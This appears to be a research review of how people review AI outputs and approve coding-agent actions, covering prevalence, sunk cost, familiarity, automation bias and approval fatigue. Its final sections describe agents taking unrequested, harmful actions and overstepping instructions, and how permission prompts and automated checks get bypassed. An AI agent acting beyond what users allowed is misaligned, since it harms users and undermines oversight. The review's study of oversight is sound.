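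Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), who tested 60 people in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute missed rare targets mainly to lapses of attention.

Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one rose by 1.80 standard deviations on average, with no reliable change in sensitivity. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average may be too high. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that trained screeners also miss rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared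 more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Some of this shift may be sensible. If missing a fault and rejecting sound work were equally harmful, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.64 who minimised harm would catch 79% of faults when half of the outputs were faulty, but only 6% when 2% were. The low-prevalence effect is therefore a problem mainly when missing a fault is much more harmful, as in cancer screening.

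The shift was also larger in experiments that told people after each image whether they were right, perhaps because the feedback kept reminding them how rare targets were. Many reviewers of AI don't get feedback so quickly, so these experiments may overstate the effect for them. In some classification tasks without feedback, the effect reverses, and people widen their idea of what counts as a target when clear examples become rare. A moderator who seldom sees an abusive chatbot reply might likewise start to flag replies that are merely curt.

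A test in which half of the outputs contain errors will therefore probably overstate the share of errors a reviewer catches in ordinary work. Even planting 20 errors in a batch of 1,000 outputs that already had 20 would double the number of errors. If errors were planted in 2% of outputs, a test would need 4,800 outputs to include 96 planted errors.

Telling reviewers how they did on planted errors can alter what the test measures. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, mixed known targets with feedback into a search task, and people then missed fewer rare targets. The benefit went mostly to the kinds of target that they had planted most often. If the same holds for AI review, a reviewer's score could improve while she continues to miss other kinds of error. (The improvement is also a reason to use planted errors as training.)

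### Isolating a sunk-cost effect

Even an accurate hit rate does not show why a reviewer misses faults. To isolate a sunk-cost effect, researchers have to randomly vary how much effort people have already put in, while keeping the work's prospects and how close it is to completion the same.

To study decisions about an agent run, researchers could give every participant the same log, the same odds of success and the same cost to finish. Before deciding, half of the participants would work on the run for an hour and the other half for five minutes. The work should be uninformative, such as tidying file names, because people who work longer usually learn more about a run's chances. More work also usually means more progress, so the experiment needs four groups, one for each combination of effort (five minutes or an hour) and progress (three or nine of ten modules done). A difference between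 the effort groups would be evidence of sunk cost, and a difference between the progress groups would be evidence of a completion effect.

To avoid the selection problem of the arithmetic task, an experiment should prevent participants from quitting before the decision under study. But assigned work may feel less like the participant's own project, and feeling responsible seems to strengthen escalation, so such an experiment could understate the effect in a real company.

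Ronayne and colleagues used a design that would suit the review of single outputs. One group earned the worse of two lottery tickets, a second received it free, and a third simply chose between the two. None of the 25 people in the third group picked the worse ticket, which suggests that few people misunderstood the offer, although a group that small cannot rule out a misunderstanding rate of about 10%. In a version for AI, some reviewers would spend an hour getting a model to write a report, others would receive the same report ready-made, and the rest would simply choose between it and a clearly better one. The first two groups could then swap their report for the better one. If those who had worked for the report kept it more often than those who had received it, the difference would be due to effort and not just ownership.

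### Isolating a familiarity effect

To measure the effect of familiarity, researchers have to randomise which outputs each reviewer has seen before and hold correctness fixed. They could prepare 200 outputs, half of them faulty, and show each reviewer a random 100 in an earlier session. Every output would then be familiar to some reviewers and new to others, so differences in difficulty would cancel out. If familiarity lowered both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, it would have shifted the reviewers' criterion, making them less willing to flag outputs as faulty.

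That design tests familiarity with particular outputs. To test familiarity with a style, researchers would have one group practise on reports in style A and another on reports in style B, then give both groups the same new reports, written in either style. Familiarity with a system is harder to isolate because working with a system also gives reviewers evidence of how reliable it is. Researchers could give everyone the same accurate figures on the system's past errors and vary only whether they have worked with it.

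The effect of familiarity is harder to isolate over weeks or months because reviewers also gain skill, get tired and learn a system's weak points. A change in how often they approve its output therefore cannot be attributed to familiarity alone. Usage records are also skewed because people who dislike a tool stop using it, so the remaining experienced users are a more trusting group.

Earlier exposure to AI can also spoil a comparison of the same person's work with and without it. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe an experiment by Vicente and colleagues in which 86 medical students practised diagnosis with or without an AI that was always wrong about one type of case. When all the students later worked without it, those who had used the AI made errors on 26% of those cases, compared with 1% of the others. If researchers had used the students' later unaided work as the "no AI" baseline,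 they would have missed most of the AI's influence. Researchers need a separate comparison group that gets the same practice without the AI.

Judging a claim at first reading greatly weakens the illusory truth effect, so a study that asks reviewers for a verdict at every exposure could remove most of the effect it is meant to find. If liking rises and then falls with repeated exposure, a study that compares only the results after one exposure and after 30 could miss a peak at ten.

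Many judgments from a few people also contain less information than they seem to. If 20 reviewers each judge 50 outputs, and judgments by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the average of all 1,000 judgments is only about as precise as the average of 170 independent ones.

### What the SCE-8 can add

A questionnaire is much cheaper than an experiment. Ronayne and colleagues developed one, the SCE-8, to measure how susceptible a person is to the sunk-cost effect. It has eight scenarios, such as a failing project that has taken a lot of time, a half-painted bedroom and a relationship that is going badly. People mark their choice for each on a scale from 0 to 5, giving a total between 0 and 40. The average among 528 people was 9.5.

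The researchers started with 18 scenarios and kept the eight that best reflected a single underlying tendency. Responses to the eight are reasonably consistent, with a score of 0.75 on Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of consistency. Ronayne and colleagues consider the scale an appropriate substitute for measuring behaviour, but its correlation with keeping the worse lottery ticket was only 0.26. If one person kept the worse ticket and another swapped it, the one who kept it would have the higher score roughly two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. The correlation may be low partly because a single choice is a noisy measure of a person's general tendency.

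In a study of AI oversight, researchers could give reviewers the SCE-8 beforehand and test whether high scorers are more likely to let failing runs continue after heavy spending. That pattern would support sunk cost as the explanation, because it would be less likely if reviewers were only inferring better prospects from the amount spent. But none of the SCE-8's scenarios involves AI, so a high average score would not show that past spending affects a team's reviews. The scale is also too weak a predictor to use for deciding who may supervise an agent.

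## Experiments with people reviewing AI outputs

In several recent experiments, researchers showed people an AI's answer and recorded whether they accepted it. Most tested whether people rely on the AI too much, and few varied anything that would reveal sunk cost or familiarity bias. The experiments do show that the set-up of a review, including how much effort it takes to reject an answer, affects whether people accept it.

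### Checking an AI's figures

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, which Harvard Data Science Review has since published, asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Next to each was a suggested value for a certain year and type of emission, which the person had to mark as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, imitating errors that language models make on such tables. They randomly varied three things:

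- Some people only had to mark a wrong value as incorrect, while others also had to type the right one.
- The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half of the people could win a bonus of £0.75 by being among the most accurate 10%.

The results come from the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion. People who had to type a correction rejected fewer wrong suggestions (hits) and fewer right ones (false alarms). Beck and colleagues stress that these people let more errors through, but they were also right slightly more often overall (68% compared with 66%). That advantage disappeared in a regression that allowed for differences between participants. Since four of the seven suggestions were wrong, accuracy could hold steady only if the false-alarm rate fell by about a third more than the hit rate.

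The task was hard. Someone who marked all seven values as incorrect would have scored 57%. People caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of the values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the values that broke the definitions in the instructions. Checking one correct suggestion required technical knowledge of how companies report emissions from purchased electricity, and 79% of people rejected it. Nobody did the task without suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether seeing the AI's value made people more or less accurate.

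### Effort still to come

Although the typing result concerns effort, it is not a sunk-cost effect, because a person deciding whether to reject a value has not yet done the typing and can avoid it by accepting. Under the standard argument against honouring sunk costs, she should take that future effort into account. Suppose a correct verdict is worth $1 to her and she would pay 20 cents to avoid typing a value. She should then reject a value only if she thinks it is at least 60% likely to be wrong, compared with 50% if rejecting required no typing.

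This may be reasonable for her but still bad for her employer. Participants earned £1.95 for the task however many errors they corrected, so correcting errors took them effort but benefited someone else.

Having to type the correct figure may also have taught people something. Someone who suspects an error and has to find the right figure may discover that the table has no better one. That would explain why wrongful rejections fell by more than justified ones, and it would mean the extra step was partly a useful check.

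Beck and colleagues recorded how long people took, but did not vary how much work they did before judging a suggestion. Slower people rejected more suggestions, both wrong and right. If time already spent made people reluctant to reject an AI's work, we would expect slower people to reject fewer. But people chose their own pace, so the slower ones may have been more careful.

### Attitudes, first impressions and pay

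A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. People with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors and were right more often, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) similarly reports a correlation of 0.35 between trusting AI in health care and accepting biased AI advice.

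Sceptics don't necessarily make better reviewers when the AI is rarely wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches 75% of wrong suggestions and rejects 45% of correct ones, while an enthusiast catches 65% and rejects 35%. When four suggestions in seven are wrong, the sceptic is right 66% of the time and the enthusiast 65%. When only 2% are wrong, the sceptic is right 55% of the time and the enthusiast 65%. The sceptic is then the better reviewer only if missed errors do much more harm than false alarms.

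The accuracy of the first three suggestions made no meaningful difference to how people treated the other seven. This is surprising because earlier studies that Beck and colleagues cite found that people rely more on a system if they see its strengths before its weaknesses, and that they avoid algorithms after seeing them err. Perhaps some people who saw three wrong suggestions didn't notice the errors, or three tables may be too few to change anyone's mind.

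The bonus had no meaningful effect either, but it was small. With a one-in-ten chance of winning £0.75, an average participant could expect to gain 7.5 pence.

### Teachers and wrong grades

Unlike Beck and colleagues' participants, who were not experts in emissions reporting, the participants in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) were 1,339 working teachers in Greece, with about 20 years of experience on average. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with five answers, a list showing which were right, and a grade of 5 out of 10. Some saw an exercise with four right answers, so the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was too harsh, while others saw one with a single right answer, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system,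 and then asked for her own grade.

The table gives the average distance between the teachers' grades and the fair one.

| Grade under review | Attributed to a colleague | Attributed to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Goulas and colleagues report these distances rather than a hit rate. If every teacher had either kept the 5 or corrected it fully, the figures for harsh grades would mean that 46% kept a colleague's grade and 53% kept an AI's. But teachers could also correct the grade partially.

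After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the AI label left them 0.30 points (22%) further from the fair grade when the 5 was harsh. When the 5 was lenient, the label made no significant difference. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of 0.30 points, although a combined analysis did find that the label mattered more for harsh grades. Teachers ended up further from the fair grade when the 5 was lenient than when it was harsh, whoever had supposedly given it.

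Most of the error in this experiment therefore has little to do with AI. Teachers left almost half of a colleague's three-point mistake in place, and the AI label added a fraction of a point to that. But teachers could easily work out the fair grade from the list of right and wrong answers, so the added deference is fairly clear evidence of automation bias, even under Jovchevski and colleagues' strict definition. That definition requires accessible evidence against the machine.

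Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let harsh AI grades stand because harshness made the AI seem competent. The evidence for this is weak. Teachers rated the grader's ability only after giving their own grade, so they may have been justifying that grade. They also rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both versions, though the gap was smaller when the AI was harsh.

Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, describes another study in which expertise didn't help much. Doctors working with an AI's classifications of patients judged a treatment moderately effective, even though patients healed exactly as often without it. Lay people had made much the same mistake in an earlier experiment.

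### Explanations and overrides

Teachers saw a grade with no reasons. Showing reviewers the AI's reasons might help them spot bad advice. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this with 228 evaluators. The evaluators screened 48 early-stage projects submitted to a social-impact competition run through MIT Solve. One group worked without AI, a second saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each project, and a third saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

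Evaluators in the two AI groups agreed with the model about 75% of the time, according to a summary of the research by Okoone, a technology company. Those who worked alone, without seeing the model's recommendations, matched them 54% of the time. So people would have disagreed with the model in about 46 of every 100 decisions, and seeing the recommendations changed about 21 of those, or nearly half, assuming they never led anyone to disagree who would otherwise have agreed.

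In the 2025 version of Lane and colleagues' paper, people given AI recommendations made better decisions than people working alone, and adding rationales brought no further improvement. In the 2026 version, as quoted by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, only recommendations without rationales improved decisions. Rationales reduced what Lane and colleagues call productive overrides, in which a person correctly overrules the AI. The harm was greatest when the model advised rejection, and evaluators given rationales rejected more projects that an expert panel would have advanced. Overall agreement with the AI was about the same with or without rationales, so the approval rate alone would not have revealed the harm.

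This experiment counted a recommendation as "wrong" if four experts disagreed with it, but experts can also misjudge a young project. Still, as in the study from Greece, people deferred most to the AI when its assessment was unfavourable. Okoone suggests that people give more weight to negative information and find a rejection easier to justify. That might explain the evaluators' behaviour, but it less obviously explains why a teacher would lower a student's grade.

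Other studies of explanations mostly found similar results. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that written explanations made people rely somewhat more on an AI's predictions but didn't substantially change their accuracy, however persuasive the text was. In *Evaluating the False Trust* (2026), one-sided explanations led people to accept more of a model's answers whether or not they were correct, which in signal detection terms is a shift in criterion. Explanations that gave arguments both for and against the answer were the only format that improved sensitivity, meaning people's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

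Explanations may have other benefits. Digital Health Insights reports a study in which explanations did not make physicians significantly more accurate but did bring their confidence closer to their actual accuracy. This can help physicians recognize when to ask for a second opinion.

### Giving up "I don't know"

Reviewers who are unsure can decline to judge, if their organisation lets them. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice affects this choice. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer any question. The researchers chose details that language models were unlikely to know, so the advice was almost always wrong.

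In some groups, people gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows how often people declined.

| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: advice on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: advice on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: advice on request, no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2: advice on request, money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3: advice on request, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
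| 3: advice on request, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| 4: advice shown automatically, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| 4: advice shown automatically, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

People with AI were also right less often. In the third experiment, with money at stake, they answered 16% of questions correctly, compared with 27% for people without AI. Answering raised their expected earnings only if they had a better than even chance of being right, so most would have earned more by declining.

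Putting money at stake made people ask for advice less often and raised their accuracy from 11% to 16% in the third experiment. This contrasts with the bonus for checking emissions figures, perhaps because each answer now had its own reward or penalty. But even then, people with AI declined far less often than people without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI may lower the threshold at which people decide they know enough to answer, but their results could also arise if AI raised people's confidence and left the threshold unchanged. In the second experiment, when no money was at stake, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. If someone answers whenever she is at least 50% confident, the advice could make her answer almost everything without changing her threshold. She would then need better information about the AI's reliability rather than a stricter threshold.

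Participants had only their own memories of the films to tell them that the advice was bad, and AI models answer many questions about films correctly. The experiments show that an unreliable AI can badly mislead people, but it is less clear that participants were unreasonable to trust it.

The evidence for bias is somewhat stronger when people can work out the answer themselves. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes experiments by Shaw and Nave that used logic puzzles with tempting wrong answers, which could be checked by thinking them through. Some participants had access to a chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers secretly varied. Orland (2026) reports in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* that, across 1,372 people, participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time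 and overruled it 19.7% of the time.

### Anchoring on the AI's answer

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. It could affect any reviewer who reads an AI's answer before forming her own view, as reviewers usually do. One possible remedy is to have reviewers form their own judgment first.

In the last of the film experiments, the AI's answer appeared whether or not people wanted it. They declined to answer about as rarely as people who had to ask for advice, so seeing an answer seems to be enough to make people decline less often. The project evaluators also moved towards recommendations they hadn't requested. Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people anchored more strongly on an AI's suggestions when their time was limited, which is a concern for anyone who reviews hundreds of outputs a day.

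An AI's answer is evidence, so people who move towards it aren't necessarily showing anchoring bias. The evaluators who saw recommendations without a rationale moved towards them and made better decisions as a result. To demonstrate a bias, researchers have to show that people moved further than the evidence justified.

The Greek experiment comes closer to this, since the list of answers gave teachers all the information they needed and the 5 added none. Assuming nobody went above the fair grade of 8, teachers who saw a colleague's harsh 5 gave about 6.6 on average. But every teacher who graded the exercise saw a 5 first, and some might have given less than 8 anyway, for instance because they thought one mistake was serious. A better test would show different teachers a 3, a 5, a 7 or no grade for the same work. Anchoring on the number also can't explain why the AI label mattered, because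 the number was 5 under both labels.

People can also give an AI's answer too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists did this, and that seeing AI predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own judgment as independent. But both can draw on the same image, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate tests.

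This is compatible with the experiment in the EDPS's list, in which radiologists became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Anyone who gives an AI any weight will do worse when it is wrong, even if she gives it less weight than she should. For the same reason, an experiment that uses only wrong advice, like the ones about films and grades, can show how much harm the advice does but not whether people would be better off ignoring the AI in general.

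### Earlier use and later use

Most participants in these experiments were using the system for the first time, whereas many reviewers have worked with theirs for months. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 people in total, and the third looked at the effect of recent use. Participants could complete simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or finding a misspelled word, with or without a chatbot.

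The first two studies show that people often used the chatbot when it didn't help. They used it on 47% of tasks, while a separate group had predicted 33%. People expected it to save about 56 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5 seconds, a saving small enough to be due to chance. On the easier tasks it made them ten seconds slower, partly because writing or pasting a prompt took so long.

In the third study, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned 592 people to start with two tasks using the chatbot, two tasks without it, or a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot. Those who had started with it used it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started without it. People who had started without it used it about as often as those who had filled in the questionnaire, so the gap arose because using the chatbot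 encouraged more use, not because working without it discouraged use.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this could be inertia, in which people carry on with whatever method they have just used. Another, more sensible reason is that someone who has used a chat box twice knows how it works, so using it again takes less effort.

A second result is more relevant to familiarity. The easy tasks were faster without the chatbot, but people who had started with it were less likely to agree that this was true. Their experience had apparently made their judgment of the tool more favourable and less accurate, which is hard to explain as learning from evidence. However, they gave this opinion after the final tasks, and more of them had just chosen to use the chatbot, so some may have been defending that choice.

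The study measured whether people used AI but did not test whether they accepted its mistakes. A person who opens a chatbot out of habit could still read its answers critically. Typing a single prompt counted as use, and some people used the chatbot only to check their own answers. The effect also appeared within minutes, so it may not last.

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, compared a familiar tool with a newer one. They gave 372 Danish primary care doctors descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection, and asked for decisions before and after showing a diagnostic signal. They presented the signal to some doctors as an AI prediction and to others as the result of a dipstick test, which doctors commonly use. The signal was equally accurate in both cases, so greater accuracy can't explain any extra trust in the dipstick test. But the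 tools differ in more than familiarity, and a doctor might prefer the dipstick test because she understands its chemistry.

Comparing people who already differ in experience is less informative. In the Greek study, the AI label had a significant effect on harsh grades among teachers who called themselves good with technology, but not among the others. The first group may be more familiar with AI, but they may also differ in age or education. The comparison was also too imprecise to establish that the label's effect differed between the groups.

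Researchers also need to distinguish familiarity from resemblance. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) asked 59 participants to rate an AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. The AI's explanations were sets of similar images, some with the same background as the original and some with varied backgrounds. Ratings were nearly the same for both kinds of explanation (55.0 and 53.6 out of 100), although a repeated background can mean that the AI is relying on something irrelevant. The experiment did not vary whether participants had seen the images before, so it doesn't test a familiarity effect.

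### What the designs can detect

A clean test varies only past investment (for sunk cost) or earlier exposure (for familiarity). The table shows how close each main experiment comes to this.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Could it detect a sunk-cost effect? | Could it detect a familiarity effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues (emissions figures) | Effort of correcting, early accuracy, bonus | No, the effort came after the verdict | No, everyone saw the same number of early suggestions |
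| Goulas and colleagues (grades) | Source and direction of the error | No | No, the label did not change anyone's experience with AI |
| Lane and colleagues (projects) | Recommendation and rationale | No | No |
| Marcoccia and colleagues (films) | Access to AI, money at stake | No | No |
| Yu and colleagues (simple tasks) | Earlier use of a chatbot | Not separately from habit | Partly, but for choosing a tool, not for accepting its errors |
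| Huang and colleagues (infections) | AI or a common test | No | Partly, mixed with other differences between the tools |

The first four experiments can therefore reveal over-reliance, or the conditions that increase it, but not whether past spending or familiarity causes it.

The film experiments allow a rough test of whether asking for advice makes people feel committed to it. If it does, people who asked should have followed the advice more, and been right less often, than people who saw it automatically. With no money at stake, those who could ask were right on 11% of questions and those who saw it automatically on 7%. With money at stake, the figures were 16% and 14%. These results show no sign of commitment, but pressing a button is a tiny investment, and people who could ask could also choose not to.

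Yu and colleagues' third study would be easier to turn into a proper test of familiarity with a tool. After the first two tasks, everyone could review the same chatbot answers, half of them faulty, and see the same figures on how often the chatbot errs. In a version lasting several weeks, people's standards might also change on their own. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, dispute the common assumption that scientists' ratings of research ideas stay fixed.

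## Approving the actions of AI agents

Most participants in those experiments judged finished answers. Programmers who use coding agents must also judge actions before the agent takes them, sometimes dozens of times in a session. The companies that make the agents keep records of these decisions, so there is plenty of data, but much of it comes from firms with a stake in the results.

### How a coding agent asks permission

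A coding agent chooses a step, such as searching a file or running a test, carries it out, and reads the result before choosing the next step. Some steps, such as copying a password to an outside server, can cause harm that doesn't show in the finished code. In its manual mode, Claude Code can read files freely but pauses before it runs a command or changes a file. The user sees the proposed command and can approve it, refuse it, or approve it and tell the agent not to ask again about similar ones. If the user refuses, the session continues and the agent can try another way.

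OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it may work without asking. By default, Codex has to ask before doing anything outside the sandbox, often something as ordinary as a network request (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session.

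In a snapshot of OpenAI's own use, 720 of 10,000 actions would have interrupted the user. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions in an afternoon asks for permission 36 times. An agent without a sandbox has to ask about every command the user hasn't already allowed, so it can reach 36 requests much sooner. One of the 18 software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

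Anthropic calls the result approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The term describes the behaviour, and tiredness is only one possible cause of it.

### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic published a controlled test of how well people review these prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, since only the displayed text had changed.

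Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. With a sample that size, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way. Anthropic also ran the same commands past an automated check, a language model that decides whether to allow each action, and it blocked 89% of them. The overlap between the two follows from the figures Anthropic gives:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
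|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the allowed commands may have looked less suspicious to people too.

Testers who approved a dangerous command made a commission error, since the evidence against it was in plain view. But Anthropic's test doesn't show that they were careless because the command came from an AI. Unlike the Greek grading experiment, it had no comparison group who thought the work came from a colleague, and testers might have approved a colleague's commands just as readily.

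### Why testers caught less as sessions went on

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Several things grow together over a session, and each could produce this decline:

| Possible cause | What grows during the session | What could help isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | The number of similar prompts answered | Vary the number of prompts in an hour of work |
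| Fatigue | Time spent concentrating | Give some testers a break |
| Trust in the agent | The number of harmless commands seen | Let some testers see the agent make a mistake |
| Sunk cost | Time and effort invested in the task | Vary the work done before the agent starts asking |

Anthropic's test varied none of these separately, so it can't assign the decline to any one bias.

Sunk cost seems the least likely of the four. A person who refuses one command keeps the work done so far and loses perhaps a minute, whereas halting a run may lose everything spent on it. Testers who want to finish a paid task could still become impatient with anything that slows them down, especially near the end.

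Trust could be partly reasonable. Under the simple rule for judging a track record described earlier, the chance that the next command is dangerous is 14% after five harmless ones and 2% after 50, so a tester has less reason to read the later prompts. But reading a short command might take only ten seconds of a programmer's time, worth about 17 cents at $60 an hour. If reading reliably reveals any danger, a 2% risk justifies it whenever the harm would exceed about $8, and deleting the wrong folder usually costs more than that.

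The decline might have occurred even if no tester became less careful. Suppose some testers are careful and always have a 20% chance of catching the command, while others click quickly and always have a 2% chance. If careful testers make up five sixths of those who see the command early, the early catch rate is 17%. Quick clickers get through more prompts, so they may be overrepresented among those who see it late. If they make up five sixths of that group, the late catch rate is 5%. Both rates match those Anthropic reports.

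Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the swap at random. Random positions would help only if testers' sessions were also similar in length, since a command can't appear after the fiftieth prompt in a session with only 30.

A smaller experiment suggests that reviewers need not get worse over a long series of reviews. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic tests in two, and had a silent defect, a fault that passed the tests, in the other two. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They found and fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. Everyone received the feedback, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

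The order of the tasks also seemed to matter. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. A failure may make people more alert, and a single success may undo that. However, the second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers found no overall difference between silent defects that came before a visible failure and those that came after one.

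Participants also had little idea when they had missed something. In 79% of the tasks where they left a silent defect in place, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on those tasks, compared with 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect.

### What the test leaves out

Anthropic reports how many dangerous commands the testers refused but not how many safe ones they refused. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether testers became worse at recognising danger or more willing to approve everything. If they refused 3% of safe commands early on and 0.5% later, their ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones would have stayed the same. If they refused 3% throughout, that ability would have fallen by about three quarters.

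Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured both kinds of error, though in a different setting. People from outside the software industry supervised a simulated personal assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people whose approval was required for every action blocked 60% of the unnecessary ones and 6% of the necessary ones.

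Several differences could explain why they did so much better than Anthropic's testers:

- Unnecessary actions made up more than a third of the total, so people had reason to expect them.
- The prompts described each action in plain language, whereas a programmer usually sees a command.
- The whole day took little more than two minutes of decisions, or about eight seconds per action.

The unnecessary actions in Yan's study were also milder than a dangerous command, and approving one wasn't always a mistake. Of the 34 people, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers might welcome, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

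Another of Yan's groups provides clearer evidence that people approve actions against their own judgment. These participants first said how the assistant should handle some sample actions, then set general rules, usually telling it to ask each time. When it asked about actions they had earlier said it should never take, they approved 24 out of 56.

Anthropic's testers also had nothing of their own at risk. Programmers seem to relax when they believe mistakes can't spread. In a survey that Salerno and colleagues ran after their interviews, 82% of 107 practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in an isolated environment, and 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Someone protecting her own company's database might therefore catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. But Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people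 more careful. A programmer working on her own project would also have more invested and might be more eager to finish.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It published the test in the post that announced the switch to automated checking by default, where it also advertised that teams using the check complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) finds it believable that constantly having to confirm actions makes people unsafe reviewers. But he notes that the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims that the check resists attacks hidden in web pages and files.

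### What approval records show

Records of ordinary use avoid the artificial setting but are harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, though its earlier post on building the automated check gave 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits before starting work. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex.

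A high approval rate is weak evidence that a reviewer isn't examining each request, because most commands are routine and deserve approval. OpenAI's automated reviewer considers every request it receives, yet it approved 713 of the 720 in the snapshot, or 99%. In a separate test, it correctly refused 90% of artificial examples of an agent overstepping its instructions.

The contrast with plans is also hard to interpret. A plan describes the whole approach, usually before the agent has done much, and a user who wants one detail changed may reject the plan to say so. A command is narrower and leaves less to disagree about. The 39% shows that users don't simply defer to whatever the agent proposes, so a general belief that the agent is always right can't explain the approvals. But users might not have rejected more commands even if they had read them as carefully as the plans.

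The 97% also covers only the prompts that users still see. In June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt. Most of those rules were very broad, such as allowing any command that starts with "python", which allows almost any action. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission prompts turned off. Trębacz and colleagues likewise found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command starting with "python".

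These rules may be the strongest sign in the records that people find the prompts burdensome, since writing a rule is a deliberate choice. They also make the approval rate hard to compare over time. If the most impatient users stop seeing prompts, the remaining users could look more careful than users in general. But if people write rules for their most routine commands, the remaining prompts are riskier than average, and approving 97% of them is more worrying.

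Anthropic also compared the harm in manual and automated sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A language model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage as serious as deleting rows from a live database. An action the user had not explicitly requested caused harm rated 7 or higher in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged automated ones.

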